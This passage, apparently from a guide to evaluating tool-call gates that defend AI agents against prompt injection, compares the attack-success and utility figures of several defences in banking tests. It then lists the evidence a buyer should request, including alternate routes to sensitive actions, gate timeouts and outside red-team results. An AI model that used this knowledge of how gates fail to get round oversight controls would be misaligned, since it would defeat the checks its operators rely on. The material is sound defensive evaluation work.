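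A gate should also improve on simpler defences by enough to justify its drawbacks. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, repeating the user's request to the model reduced attack success from 46.5% to 31.9% with no loss of benign utility. Giving the agent only the tools that seemed necessary for the task reduced attack success to 11.8%, but benign utility fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. The gate reduced attack success to zero, with benign utility of 70.8%. A shop that can't afford to lose $2,400 has good reason to accept that drop in utility, but a shop whose agent only reads public web pages may not.

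### Evidence to ask for

A buyer or auditor should give the most weight to tests on the buyer's own tools and tasks, since the Progent and CaMeL results vary so much between set-ups. The supplier should be able to provide:

1. The versions of the gate, model, rules and benchmark in each test, and the results for the same agent without the gate.
2. Counts for each area as well as percentages, with the number of crashed or missing runs and how the supplier scored them.
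3. A record of every attack that lists the calls the agent attempted, the gate's decisions and the effects on the tools, including damage outside the attacker's stated goal.
4. Results for forbidden calls sent directly to the gate, and for the same calls with the gate switched off.
5. A list of every route to each sensitive action in the buyer's own installation, with the result of trying each one.
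6. Logs from tests in which the decision service stopped, timed out or returned an unreadable reply.
7. A report from outside testers who had the rules and could keep trying, including how long they spent and what got through.
8. Every refusal from a trial on ordinary work, the number of requests for human approval, and the delay for a whole task.
9. The test scripts, so that the buyer can run them again whenever the model, a tool or a rule changes.
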